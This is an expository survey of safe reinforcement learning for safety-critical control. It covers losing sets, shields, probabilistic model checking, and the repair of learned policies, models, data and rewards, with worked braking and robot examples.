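# Safe reinforcement learning in safety-critical control: model repair and constrained exploration

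## The danger of trial and error in control, and what a safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying them out and observing the results. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, especially when good behaviour is easier to score than to write down as rules. Safe reinforcement learning deals with machines for which a bad trial does damage. It borrows from control theory, which starts from a model of the machine and derives guarantees for known operating conditions. Learning from data adapts better to new conditions, but Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) observe in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that this adaptability has traditionally meant giving up formal guarantees.

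The learning program, or agent, observes the current state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Its policy, which control engineers call the controller, is its rule for picking an action in each state. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). The next state depends only on the current state and action. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a set of states joined by transition probabilities. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

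In most applications the agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance. It has to learn them by acting, and sometimes it must explore, which means taking an action other than the one that looks best so far. Under one common rule, the agent picks a random action with some small probability. At ten decisions a second and a probability of 0.05, it takes one random action every two seconds on average. In a computer game, a bad random action loses the agent a few points.

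### A car approaching a wall

Consider a car that drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance d to the wall and its speed v, and its action is the acceleration, which ranges from zero to full braking at strength B. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) both use emergency braking as a worked example, because a learned policy can be checked against the correct answer from elementary mechanics. Under full braking, the car takes v/B seconds to stop and its average speed is v/2, so it travels v²/(2B) metres. At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and B = 5 m/s², it stops in four seconds and 40 metres.

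If the car is instead 30 metres from the wall at the same speed, it has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Even with full braking, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s, and every other available action ends in a harder impact.

The unsafe set contains the states that the car must never enter, which here are those where it is at the wall and still moving. The losing set contains the unsafe set and every other state from which no choice of actions can guarantee avoiding it. For this car, the losing set is every state with d < v²/2B. Robotics has other names for the same idea. *Inevitable collision states* defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows, and *The region of inevitable collision* illustrates it with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall. For this section's car, the region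 is hardly larger than the obstacle at low speed, but its depth grows with the square of the speed, from 10 metres at 10 m/s to 40 at 20 m/s and 90 at 30 m/s.

The difference between the two sets matters when a filter checks the car's actions for safety. Suppose the filter blocks only actions that would put the car into the wall within the next tenth of a second. At 30 metres it blocks nothing, since the car moves at most two metres in that time, and it keeps approving actions until the car is almost touching the wall. But the crash became unavoidable when the car failed to brake at 40 metres, half a second before it reached the 30-metre mark. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the example of a car already too fast to brake to explain why correcting single steps fails. They also point out that an exact losing set can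 be intractable to compute, and that no algorithm can compute it for sufficiently general systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour. A formula gives the losing set in the wall example, but in harder cases tools compute approximations.

A digital controller cannot wait for the 40-metre line to brake, because it decides only once per cycle. It has to check whether the car could still stop after one more cycle without braking. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) builds this check into a proved safety controller, which compares the distance to an obstacle with the minimum safe distance for one full cycle. For a car holding 20 m/s with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the last safe point to start braking is 42 metres from the obstacle.

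### Training on the machine

An agent that starts with no information about the brakes can find the 40-metre line only by crossing it, and it will cross it often. An ordinary agent explores at random and, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes, carries out undesired actions many times before it learns which ones earn reward. The delay before the penalty makes learning harder. A car that starts braking at 39 metres, one metre late, hits the wall at about 3 m/s, more than three seconds and thirty decisions afterwards. The agent receives the penalty at the wall and has to trace it back to the late braking. If the reward also favours a quick arrival, the best policy brakes as late as it can, and training pushes the car towards the edge of the losing set.

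*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two barriers to training during deployment: standard algorithms need many interactions, and those interactions must be safe. Reducing the number of interactions can conflict with safety, because the agent learns most by visiting the states it knows least about.

Trial and error can be dangerous even when the controller lacks only one fact about the system. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) analyses a car for which only the braking strength, B, is unknown. Each episode starts at a fixed distance D from a wall. The controller chooses an entry speed, brakes fully and records a noisy measurement of the deceleration. The fastest safe entry speed is √(2DB). A natural rule is to average the measurements so far and treat the result as the true value of B. If the average is too high, the car enters too fast to stop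 in time. With symmetric noise this happens half the time, and more measurements make the overestimates smaller but not less frequent.

To keep the chance of overshooting in one episode below δ, the controller must subtract a margin of at least (σ/√n)·Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) from its estimate, where σ is the noise of one measurement, n the number of measurements and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 m/s², 25 measurements averaging 5 m/s² and a tolerated risk of one per cent, the margin is about 0.23 m/s². Over 40 metres, this lowers the entry speed only from 20 to about 19.5 m/s. Saligrama proves that, with a somewhat larger margin that covers all episodes at once, the car stays safe with high probability throughout, and its average shortfall against a controller that knows B tends to zero.

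This result depends on the safe braking manoeuvre also being the informative one, and on the car being able to repeat it from the same starting point. Saligrama's contrasting example is a device whose commands earn reward but use up thermal headroom at a rate that depends on unknown wear. Every informative command uses up some of the headroom that a worn device would need, so the controller can gather only a limited amount of evidence without risking overheating it. Longer tasks require more evidence because the tolerated risk shrinks. On long enough tasks, a controller that must be safe for both a healthy and a worn device therefore cannot safely learn enough to keep pace in reward with one that knows the device is healthy.

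### Training in a simulator

The obvious way to avoid crashing real cars during training is to train in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress of this approach. Simulators now run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, and policies trained in them have guided four-legged robots over difficult terrain and beaten human champions at drone racing. Simulation completely solves the safety problem for the training phase, and it also makes large numbers of trials much more practical.

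The simulated machine still differs from the real one. Contact and friction are hard to model. Simulators rarely include the battery, although a drop in voltage cuts the torque a motor can deliver, and most assume that motors respond instantly. Small errors of this kind can make the car crash. Suppose a policy has learned in simulation, with B = 5 m/s², to brake at 41 metres and stop with a metre to spare. If the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s. If they deliver 5 m/s² but respond a fifth of a second late, it hits at about 5.5 m/s.

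Optimisation tends to find such weak points. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors, and that transferring it to a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby. The steps they recommend for a successful transfer include testing the policy on the real machine, adjusting the simulator to match the results and training again. The simulator therefore reduces the number of physical trials but does not eliminate them, and the first trial uses a policy untested in the real world.

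### Repair and constrained exploration

One way to intervene is to repair a controller or model after learning, when it fails a safety check. Policy repair changes a trained controller as little as possible so that it satisfies a safety property. If the car's policy brakes at 38 metres when travelling at 20 m/s, a repair makes it brake at 42 metres in that situation and leaves its behaviour elsewhere alone. Retraining is cruder because it alters the policy everywhere and, as Kresse and colleagues argue, may introduce new failures. Model repair also looks for the smallest change, but in the model's transition probabilities. If the car with its policy crashes too often in the model, the repair changes these probabilities just enough to bring the crash rate down to an acceptable level. Somebody then has to find a physical change, such as better brakes, that corresponds to the change in the model.

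Constrained exploration acts earlier by limiting which actions or policies the agent may try while it learns. This is often done with a shield, or safety filter, which checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any it cannot show to be safe. For the car, a shield lets the agent coast only if the distance at the end of the cycle will still be at least v²/2B. If the shield uses the correct B and the car starts outside the losing set, the car does not crash even in its first episode.

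Repair does not prevent damage during training, so it suits controllers that learned in a simulator or from recorded data. Engineers can wait to apply it until they know what the finished policy does, whereas a shield requires knowledge of the brakes before learning begins. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that hard guarantees of this kind are not available where no suitable safety model exists. Brunke and colleagues want safety both during learning and in the final policy, partly because hardware failures are expensive. An engineer can use both methods on one machine.

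### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee needs an exactly worded property, which can be written in temporal logic, a family of formal languages that add words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For the car, the property could be "always not crashed, and eventually stopped at the line". The second half is necessary because a parked car satisfies the first. Model checking is an algorithm that decides whether a model satisfies such a formula, or computes the probability that it does.

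The same property can come with guarantees of very different strength. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels, which translate to the car as follows.

| Strength | Condition | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on average cost | Expected total cost of a run ≤ d | The impact speed, averaged over all runs, is at most 0.1 m/s |
| Bound with high probability | Probability of no violation ≥ 1 − δ | At most one run in a hundred ends in the wall |
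| Bound in every case the model allows | No violation under any permitted behaviour | The car stops in time for every braking strength from 4 to 6 m/s² |

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a safety budget, which is the bound on average cost. Ninety-nine clean stops and one crash at 10 m/s give an average impact speed of 0.1 m/s, so the policy in the table may hit the wall once in a hundred runs at the speed of the doomed car above. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. If the cost instead counts crashes, an average of at most 0.01 per run implies that no more than one run in a hundred contains a crash. Some methods at this level don't guarantee a bound and only penalize violations to encourage the agent to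 avoid them.

The period that a safety probability covers is easy to overlook. If the car has a 0.999 probability of being safe at each step and takes ten steps a second, its chance of driving for ten minutes (6,000 steps) without a violation is about 0.25 per cent, assuming violations are independent. Saligrama's definition avoids this problem by bounding the probability of any violation over the whole task. Testing alone can rarely establish that a failure probability is very small. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence, or 5.8 per cent after 50 trials. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

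Krasowski and colleagues call a method provably safe only if the bound holds in every permitted case, during training as well as afterwards. This requires a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including measurement errors and disturbances. Such a model makes the controller cautious. If the car's brakes can deliver anywhere between 4 and 6 m/s², it has to allow 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, although about 33 would be enough at the strongest braking. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) considers this caution worthwhile where a single violation is catastrophic, and prefers softer constraints for exploration in simulation or for limits that only express a preference. Even hard guarantees often cover a weakened property. Krasowski and colleagues note that specifications for automated driving commonly leave out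 unavoidable collisions caused by other road users.

All three bounds are statements about a model. On ice, where B = 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop, and a correct proof that assumes braking between 4 and 6 m/s² does not apply. An average or a probability estimated on dry roads does not apply there either. The terms in the formula are another source of error, because the system must use sensor data to decide whether "crashed" or "obstacle" applies. *Physical AI* stresses that exact verification of a temporal-logic formula does not show that the system has recognised the right objects.

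A subtler failure occurs when the model's assumptions make the controller's task too easy. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) studies an automated car that must stop for stationary obstacles. The model assumes that an obstacle appears only where the car can still stop in front of it. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right at the bumper. But if the model chooses the obstacle's position afresh in every control cycle, the obstacle moves back as the car advances, and a controller that never brakes can be proved safe. Assumptions can also be so tight that they leave the controller nothing to decide, or allow no behaviour at all, in which case any safety requirement holds trivially. Selvaraj and colleagues prove conditions that rule out both errors. These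 conditions concern only the logic of the model, so engineers still have to measure the car's actual braking performance.

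## Repairing a robot's learned policy with a probabilistic model checker

Before running a finished policy on the robot, engineers can use a probabilistic model checker to compute how likely the policy's Markov chain is to reach the unsafe set. If the probability is 16 per cent and they can accept only 0.1 per cent, they need to lower it. For the car in the previous section, that meant changing the transition probabilities by fitting better brakes. But a learned policy often picks its actions at random, with fixed probabilities in each state, and the chain's transition probabilities also depend on these. Engineers can adjust the action probabilities by changing only the software, so a method for repairing Markov chains can also repair a policy.

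### The model repair problem

In *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011) start from a Markov chain that violates a property such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 1/8". The engineer decides which states are controllable and adds adjustable parameters to the transition probabilities out of them, so that each state's probabilities still sum to one. The result is a parametric Markov chain. The model repair problem is to find parameter values that make the chain satisfy the property while minimizing a cost function, typically a weighted sum of the squared parameters, with large weights on the changes the engineer most wants to avoid. A repair may not create or delete transitions.

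One of their examples is a procedure by Knuth and Yao that imitates a die with coin tosses. The player gets a 1 by tossing heads, heads, tails. Three heads in a row send the player back to the position after the first head. If the three tosses land heads with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of getting a 1 without going back is p₁p₂(1 − p₃), and each trip round the loop multiplies it by p₂p₃. Adding up all the possible numbers of trips gives

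p₁p₂(1 − p₃) / (1 − p₂p₃).

With fair coins, this probability is 1/6, as it should be. Suppose the property requires it to be at most 1/8. If the player uses the same biased coin for every toss, the formula reduces to p²/(1 + p), where p is the probability of heads, and the repair has to lower p from 0.5 to about 0.42. With three different coins, there are three parameters, and the weights determine which coin changes most.

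The formula is a rational function, meaning a fraction of two polynomials. Software can derive it for any parametric chain by removing one state at a time. To remove state s, it adds the detour through s to the direct probability of going from i to j:

P′(i, j) = P(i, j) + P(i, s)·P(s, j) / (1 − P(s, s)).

The denominator accounts for the times the chain stays in s before leaving. When only the start and end states remain, the formula for the probability of reaching the bad state is complete. Bartocci and colleagues used the tool PARAM to derive the formula and an optimisation program to minimise the cost while keeping the probability within the bound. The optimiser searches outward from the unchanged model and may return a solution that is better only than those near it. Sometimes no solution exists. In one of their examples, the probability is (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3), which is lowest at v =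 0, where it equals 2/3, so no value of v can satisfy a bound below 2/3.

Their largest case study concerned an attack on the servers that translate internet names into addresses. The defender can adjust one parameter, the number of port numbers that an attacker has to guess among, and the repair computed how many would keep the attack's success probability below 5 per cent. PARAM took 0.39 seconds for a model with 10 states and almost nine hours for one with 14,992 states, although both had only one parameter. The larger state space did not slow the optimiser, so the bottleneck was deriving the formula.

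A policy makes this harder because its action probabilities in each state are separate parameters, and there can be thousands of them. Each time the software removes a state, it multiplies and adds fractions of polynomials in these parameters, and it has to compute greatest common divisors of large polynomials to simplify the result.

### Greedy local repair

Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015), in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, do without the formula. They keep a number in place of every parameter and run an ordinary model checker, which gives each state s its probability p(s) of eventually reaching the unsafe set. This probability measures how dangerous the state is. Their algorithm then shifts probability from more dangerous successor states to less dangerous ones, in one state at a time:

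1. Start with the probabilities of the learned policy.
2. Run the model checker to compute p(s) for every state.
3. If p at the start state is no higher than the bound λ, stop. The policy now satisfies the property.
4. Otherwise, find the most probable path from the start to the unsafe set, and look along it for a state whose probabilities can still shift towards safer successors. If there is none, try the next most probable path.
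5. If no path contains such a state, stop without meeting the bound.
6. Shift the probabilities in the chosen state, preferring the shift that keeps the parameters closest to their original values, and return to step 2.

In step 4 the algorithm prioritizes states near the end of the path. If it repaired an early state first, repairing a state further along could change which of the early state's successors are safest, and the first repair might have to be undone.

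Their worked example has a robot, a ball and two places. At every step the ball is equally likely to be at either place next. The robot catches the ball when both are at the same place, and catching it at place 2 is dangerous. A robot at place 1 stays there with probability 1/2 + x, and a robot at place 2 stays there with probability 1/2 + y. Both parameters must lie between −0.4 and 0.4. If the ball starts at place 1 and the robot at place 2, the probability of a dangerous catch is

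(1 − x + y) / (2 − x − y),

which is 1/2 for the unrepaired policy, x = y = 0.

The danger is 0 after a safe catch, 1 after a dangerous catch and 1/2 while the ball is free. When the robot is at place 1 and the ball is at place 2, staying is equally likely to lead to a safe catch or a free ball, so the average danger of the next state is 1/4. If the robot moves, the average is 3/4, so the algorithm makes staying more likely. Raising x to 0.2 increases the probability of staying from 0.5 to 0.7, which lowers the average danger of the next state from 0.5 to 0.4. When the model checker recomputes the probabilities, this state's own danger is 1/3, which is lower than 0.4 because the robot may return to the state and benefit again. The danger at the start falls from 1/2 to 4/9.

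Setting y to −1/13 (about −0.08) and leaving x unchanged is a much smaller repair that also gives exactly 4/9. The algorithm ignores the size of the repair when it chooses which state to change, and Pathak and colleagues accept that it may miss the smallest one. An optimiser with the full formula would have found a smaller change.

In the formula, the danger falls as x rises and as y falls, so no repair in this example can bring it below 0.2/2, or 1/10, its value at x = 0.4 and y = −0.4. If the bound is 1/20, the algorithm stops at step 5, and the engineer has to relax the bound or widen the range of the parameters.

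### What the two theorems guarantee

A local repair lowers the average danger of the next state in every state that it changes. It leaves the probabilities in all other states unchanged and does not add or delete transitions. By the soundness theorem, no state is more dangerous after a local repair than before, and at least one is less dangerous. To prove this, Pathak and colleagues repeatedly apply the new transition probabilities to the old danger values. The values never rise, and they converge to the correct ones for the repaired chain. An engineer can therefore interrupt the algorithm at any point and still have a policy that is at least as safe in the model as the original.

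The completeness theorem has two parts. First, in any endless sequence of local repairs, the probability shifted per repair tends to zero, so the algorithm terminates if every repair shifts at least some fixed minimum or as much as the parameter ranges allow. Second, once no local repair remains, the danger at the start is as low as any permitted parameter values can make it without adding or removing transitions.

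Pathak and colleagues state the second part of the theorem for every parametric chain, but it fails when several states share a parameter. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, then crashes with probability 0.5 − x on the left and 0.5 + x on the right. The overall crash probability is 0.5 − 0.8x, so setting x = 0.4 would cut it from 0.5 to 0.18. But every change to x raises the crash probability on one side, so no change counts as a local repair and the algorithm stops with the overall probability still at 0.5. The theorem holds for a policy that sets its action probabilities independently in each state, which is the case that matters for a learned controller.

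Because the repair cannot create transitions, it works only on stochastic policies. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in each state and the others probability 0, which leaves no probability that the repair can shift between actions. Even in a stochastic policy, the repair can make a dangerous action very rare but cannot remove it if that would delete a transition.

### Results on the grid robot

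Pathak and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that must cross a square grid to reach a target without entering fatal cells. The robot had learned its policy by reinforcement learning, and the repair had to reduce the probability of ending in a fatal cell to 0.001. They stopped any run that took longer than 45 minutes.

| Grid | States | Repairs between model checks | Fatal probability before | Fatal probability after | Time |
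|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 2,305 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 2 s |
| 128 × 128 | 16,385 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 24 s |
| 256 × 256 | 65,537 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 193 s |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.101 | Timeout |
| 512 × 512 | 262,145 | 20 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 167 s |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,577 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.104 | Timeout |
| 1024 × 1024 | 1,048,577 | 100 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 407 s |

The shifts took a few thousandths of a second in total. Almost all the time went into model checking and searching for the next state to repair. On the largest grid, the algorithm completed only three repairs before the timeout. Repairing many states between model checks avoids most of this work, but each repair in a batch then relies on outdated danger values, and the batch can change the policy more than the bound requires. This happened on the 512 × 512 grid, where the batches reduced the risk to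 zero at the printed precision. Pathak and colleagues note that the algorithm may have to go back to an earlier stage when a batch overshoots.

On the largest grid, the fatal probability was still 0.036 after three batches of 100 repairs, 36 times the bound. The paper describes this run as terminating in time but does not explain why it stopped there. The method therefore met its target only on grids of up to about 260,000 states.

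Where the algorithm succeeded, it altered only 621 of 17,859 transitions on the smallest grid and 888 of 521,219 on the 256 × 256 grid. Each repair altered about eight transitions, all leading out of one cell. But the experiment did not measure how often the repaired robot still reached its target. The algorithm counts any shift away from danger as an improvement, even a shift towards cells where the robot goes round in circles. An engineer who wants a useful robot therefore has to check a second property, such as a minimum probability of reaching the target.

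The same paper includes repairs of a protocol for anonymous messages and a design for unreliable hardware, two standard test models from outside robotics in which states share parameters. The largest version has 6.5 million states, and its repair took about eleven and a half minutes. Most of these repairs ended close to their bounds, but the repair of a version with three million states stopped at 0.416 against a bound of 0.332.

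### Other ways to repair a chain

Later methods preserve more of the original optimisation problem. *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017) multiplies each adjustable probability by a factor instead of adding a parameter to it. This form lets a solver replace the hard optimisation problem with a series of convex ones, in which every local optimum is global. Chatzieleftheriou and Katsaros instead reduce the number of states by repairing an abstraction of the chain, and tested this on models such as the dice game craps.

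When the policy has not been fixed, the repair has to make the MDP safe for every possible choice of actions. In *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013) consider an exact solution infeasible and offer two approximations. One divides the parameter space into regions and returns an interval that contains the minimum repair cost. The other samples parameter values, which is faster but doesn't show how far the repair's cost is from the minimum.

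*Model Repair Revamped* (Češka, Dehnert and colleagues, 2019) drops the ban on adding and deleting transitions. The engineer lists finitely many options for each open choice, such as which action a deterministic policy takes in a given state, and each combination of options gives one candidate chain. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of choices. Even deciding whether any candidate satisfies the property is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases.

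Češka and colleagues describe two ways to avoid checking every candidate. The first runs the model checker on a single candidate. If the candidate fails, the model checker returns the fragment of the chain responsible, and the algorithm discards every other candidate containing that fragment. The second starts with all candidates and computes a lower and an upper bound on their probabilities of reaching the bad state. If the lower bound is too high, no repair exists. If the bounds are inconclusive, the algorithm splits the candidates into smaller groups and computes bounds for each.

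Anyone with a model good enough to check a policy could also use it to compute a safe policy directly, so all these methods face the objection that repair may be unnecessary. For the robot and ball, the safest policy is the one at x = 0.4 and y = −0.4. But the safest policy ignores the reward, and the learned policy may encode a great deal of useful behaviour that the safety property does not cover. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) still describes computing policies that provably satisfy rich temporal specifications while optimising reward as a long-standing challenge. Repair is an easier compromise, since it starts from a policy that already earns reward and changes it in few places.

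### Experiments with robots

The robotics work behind the greedy algorithm began with a robot that played air hockey against a human. In *Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints*, Metta, Natale and colleagues (2010) wanted the robot to learn to concede fewer goals while the control system stayed safe throughout the learning. They modeled the system with automata, machines that move between a finite number of modes, and checked it with verification tools. In their experiments, this kept the system safe without greatly harming the robot's play. Researchers still use air hockey to test robot learning. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference in which entries that combined learning with prior knowledge did better than those that relied on data alone.

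The group's next study, *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013), enforced safety after learning instead of during it. The humanoid robot iCub had to reach for objects close to obstacles. To avoid physical damage during trial and error, it learned in a simulator. The group then used probabilistic model checking tools to look for unsafe behaviour in the learned policy, and an automated procedure to correct it. They concluded that automated repair is feasible and highly effective at bounding the probability of unsafe behaviour.

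Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014), in *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, prefer repairing a learned policy to making the learning process safer. They argue that adding safety as a second learning objective does not ensure safe behaviour everywhere, and that methods that build safety into the learning algorithm produce deterministic policies, which are less flexible. They limit their own claim to robots whose state space meets certain restrictions.

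By 2015 the procedure was to learn a policy, verify it, and repair it with greedy local methods until it met the requirements. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015) describes the earlier test cases as relatively simple and confined, and considers a robot that goes from the factory to a home. There the user can tune the robot's behaviour, which may make a verified policy unsafe again, so the study examines whether repair can correct such changes too. The choice of model checker also matters because model checking takes up much of the running time. *Evaluating probabilistic model checking tools for verification of robot control policies* compares three model checkers on real and simulated robots that navigate, reach and handle objects.

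Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella give the fullest account of the approach in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2018). They set out to bound the risk that an agent damages itself or its environment "once learning is over". They compared several kinds of repair on an artificially generated problem and found their method more effective than comparable ones. Because the repair happens after learning, it does not protect the robot during training. Boetius and Leue (2024) also allow unsafe behaviour in training and aim to exclude it in deployment, but their policies are neural networks, which need different repair methods.

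The guarantee also no longer holds once learning resumes, because every update changes the policy that the model checker examined. The iCub study suggests that the whole procedure could, in principle, run step by step alongside routine learning. This is plausible for a few thousand states, since repairs at that scale take seconds for the grid robot. A neural-network policy that reads continuous sensor values does not yield a finite chain to check. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents techniques for verifying such policies with a probabilistic model checker.

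### Errors in the learned probabilities

The risk that a model checker computes depends on the model's transition probabilities, which usually come from data. In *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016) simulated a wheelchair that a person and a computer steer together on an 8 × 8 grid, where a robotic vacuum cleaner moves at random. The complete model has 2,304 states. They first used recorded commands to estimate how one participant steered. In the model, this person would reach the exit without a collision with probability 0.546, below the 0.7 required by the specification.

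Jansen and colleagues applied the greedy algorithm to the person's estimated policy. They restricted each transition probability to the range that the wheelchair's available actions can produce, because a repaired chain is useful only if some policy can produce it. They then used the repaired chain to compute a policy for the computer, which would arrive safely with probability 0.906 if it steered alone. Blending this policy with the person's commands gave a probability of 0.747, and the blended policy's probability for each action differed from the person's by at most 0.27.

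This number holds only if the person keeps steering as estimated. To limit the error of the estimate, Jansen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. It implies that an estimated probability is within ε of the true value, with confidence 1 − δ, after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent samples. For an error of 0.1 at 99 per cent confidence, this is 265 samples. But an error of 0.1 would be enough to bring the wheelchair from 0.747 down to 0.647, below the 0.7 that the repair was meant to ensure. An error of at most 0.047 would preserve the guarantee, and that takes about 1,200 samples.

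The same calculation applies to the robot and ball. After the largest permitted repair, the robot goes to place 1 with probability 0.9 at every step. If the ball goes to place 2 with probability q, the danger is 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)), which is 1/10 for q = 0.5. If the engineers watched 265 moves and the ball went to place 2 in about half of them, the true q could still be 0.6, which would make the danger 0.143. With four times as many observations, q could still be 0.55 and the danger 0.12.

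Small bounds need far more data. If a robot takes 100 steps and may fail with probability 0.001 over the whole run, its average risk per step can be no more than about one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, ruling out a higher risk takes about 300,000 steps without a failure. Errors in the estimated probabilities also add up over a run. If they misplace at most a share ε of the total in each state, the computed risk over H steps can be wrong by as much as Hε. This problem did not arise in the grid experiment because Pathak and colleagues took the model of the environment as given.

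Repair can make errors in the model worse. It moves probability towards the states that look safest in the model, and some of those look safe only because the data happened to contain few failures there. It also sends the robot more often into states that the original policy seldom visited, where the estimates rest on the fewest samples. If a dangerous transition never occurred in the data, a model built from simple counts gives it probability zero, so the algorithm treats it as impossible.

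A more cautious approach replaces each estimated probability with an interval and requires the property to hold for every value in it. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) includes such models, called bounded-parameter MDPs, in its related work, along with perturbation analysis, which studies how much small changes in the transition probabilities can change the result. For the ball, the 265 observations give an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, so the repaired robot's danger could be as high as 0.143. To keep the danger at or below 1/10 over the whole interval, the robot would have to go to place 1 with probability 0.93 instead of 0.9, and 0.93 is outside the range the engineers had allowed.

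## Repairing the model, the data or the reward a controller was learned from

A controller can be faulty because its training data contains errors or because its reward makes a dangerous action look worthwhile. Correcting only the policy leaves the cause in place, so retraining can bring the fault back. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) extends repair to the data and the reward.

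They start from a dataset, a learning procedure that turns it into an MDP, and a temporal-logic property that the MDP violates. As in the previous section, each repair looks for the cheapest change, among those the engineer permits, that makes the property hold:

- Model repair changes the MDP's transition probabilities.
- Reward repair changes the reward function, so that the policy with the highest expected reward satisfies the property.
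- Data repair changes the dataset, so that the MDP learned from it satisfies the property.

The procedure tries model repair or reward repair first, depending on which part the engineer wants to change. If no permitted change satisfies the property, it tries data repair, and if that fails too, it reports that it cannot satisfy the property. SRI International's patent text *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, from the same group, adds that each repair tries small changes before larger ones.

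Data repair, like model repair, uses the rational-function method of the previous section. Each recorded run, or trace, gets a weight between 0 (dropped) and 1 (kept). The learned probability of going from s to s′ is the weighted count of moves from s to s′ divided by the weighted count of all moves out of s. This is a fraction of two polynomials in the weights, so the same model checker and optimiser can work on it.

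### A car overtaking a van

The example for reward repair is a car that must overtake a van. States S0 to S4 are successive positions in the right lane, and S5 to S9 are the positions beside them in the left lane. The car collides with the van in S2, reaches its target in S4, and in S10 has left the road or failed to return to its lane in time. It can go forward or change lanes to the left or right. A human expert goes forward to S1, moves left to S6, passes the van, moves back to S3 and arrives at S4.

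Ghosh and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and obtained

reward(s) = 0.38·lane(s) + 0.29·distance(s) + 1.21·target(s),

where distance is measured to the nearest unsafe state and target marks S4. The best policy for this reward goes forward in S1, straight into the van. A likely reason is that a collision in this model does not end the trip. The car can still choose actions in S2 and carry on through S3 to the target, which takes three moves from S1, while the expert's route takes five.

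The repair works on action values. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value, so the repair looks for the smallest change in the three weights that satisfies

Q(S1, left) > Q(S1, forward).

If the car's later actions stay the same, the difference between these two values is a weighted sum, 0.38·Δlane + w·Δdistance + 1.21·Δtarget. Each Δ is the extra amount of a feature that the car collects over the rest of the trip by going left. Going left keeps the car further from danger, so a large enough w makes the difference positive. The optimiser raised w from 0.29 to 0.39 and kept the other weights the same. With these weights, the best policy changes lane in S1.

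The constraint rules out only one action. A policy that turned right in S1, off the road, could also satisfy it, so an engineer generally needs one constraint for each wrong action. Changing w also altered the policy in S8, where the car used to go forward and now returns to the right lane, as the expert does. This change is harmless, but others might not be, so the engineer has to recheck the whole policy after a reward repair.

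The example is also weaker than it looks, because the repair removed a fault that matters only if the car ends up in S1. The unrepaired policy already makes the car change lane in S0, where it starts. If every move succeeds, the car passes the van in the left lane, returns at S9 and never visits S1. A model checker computing the collision probability from S0 would therefore have found no violation.

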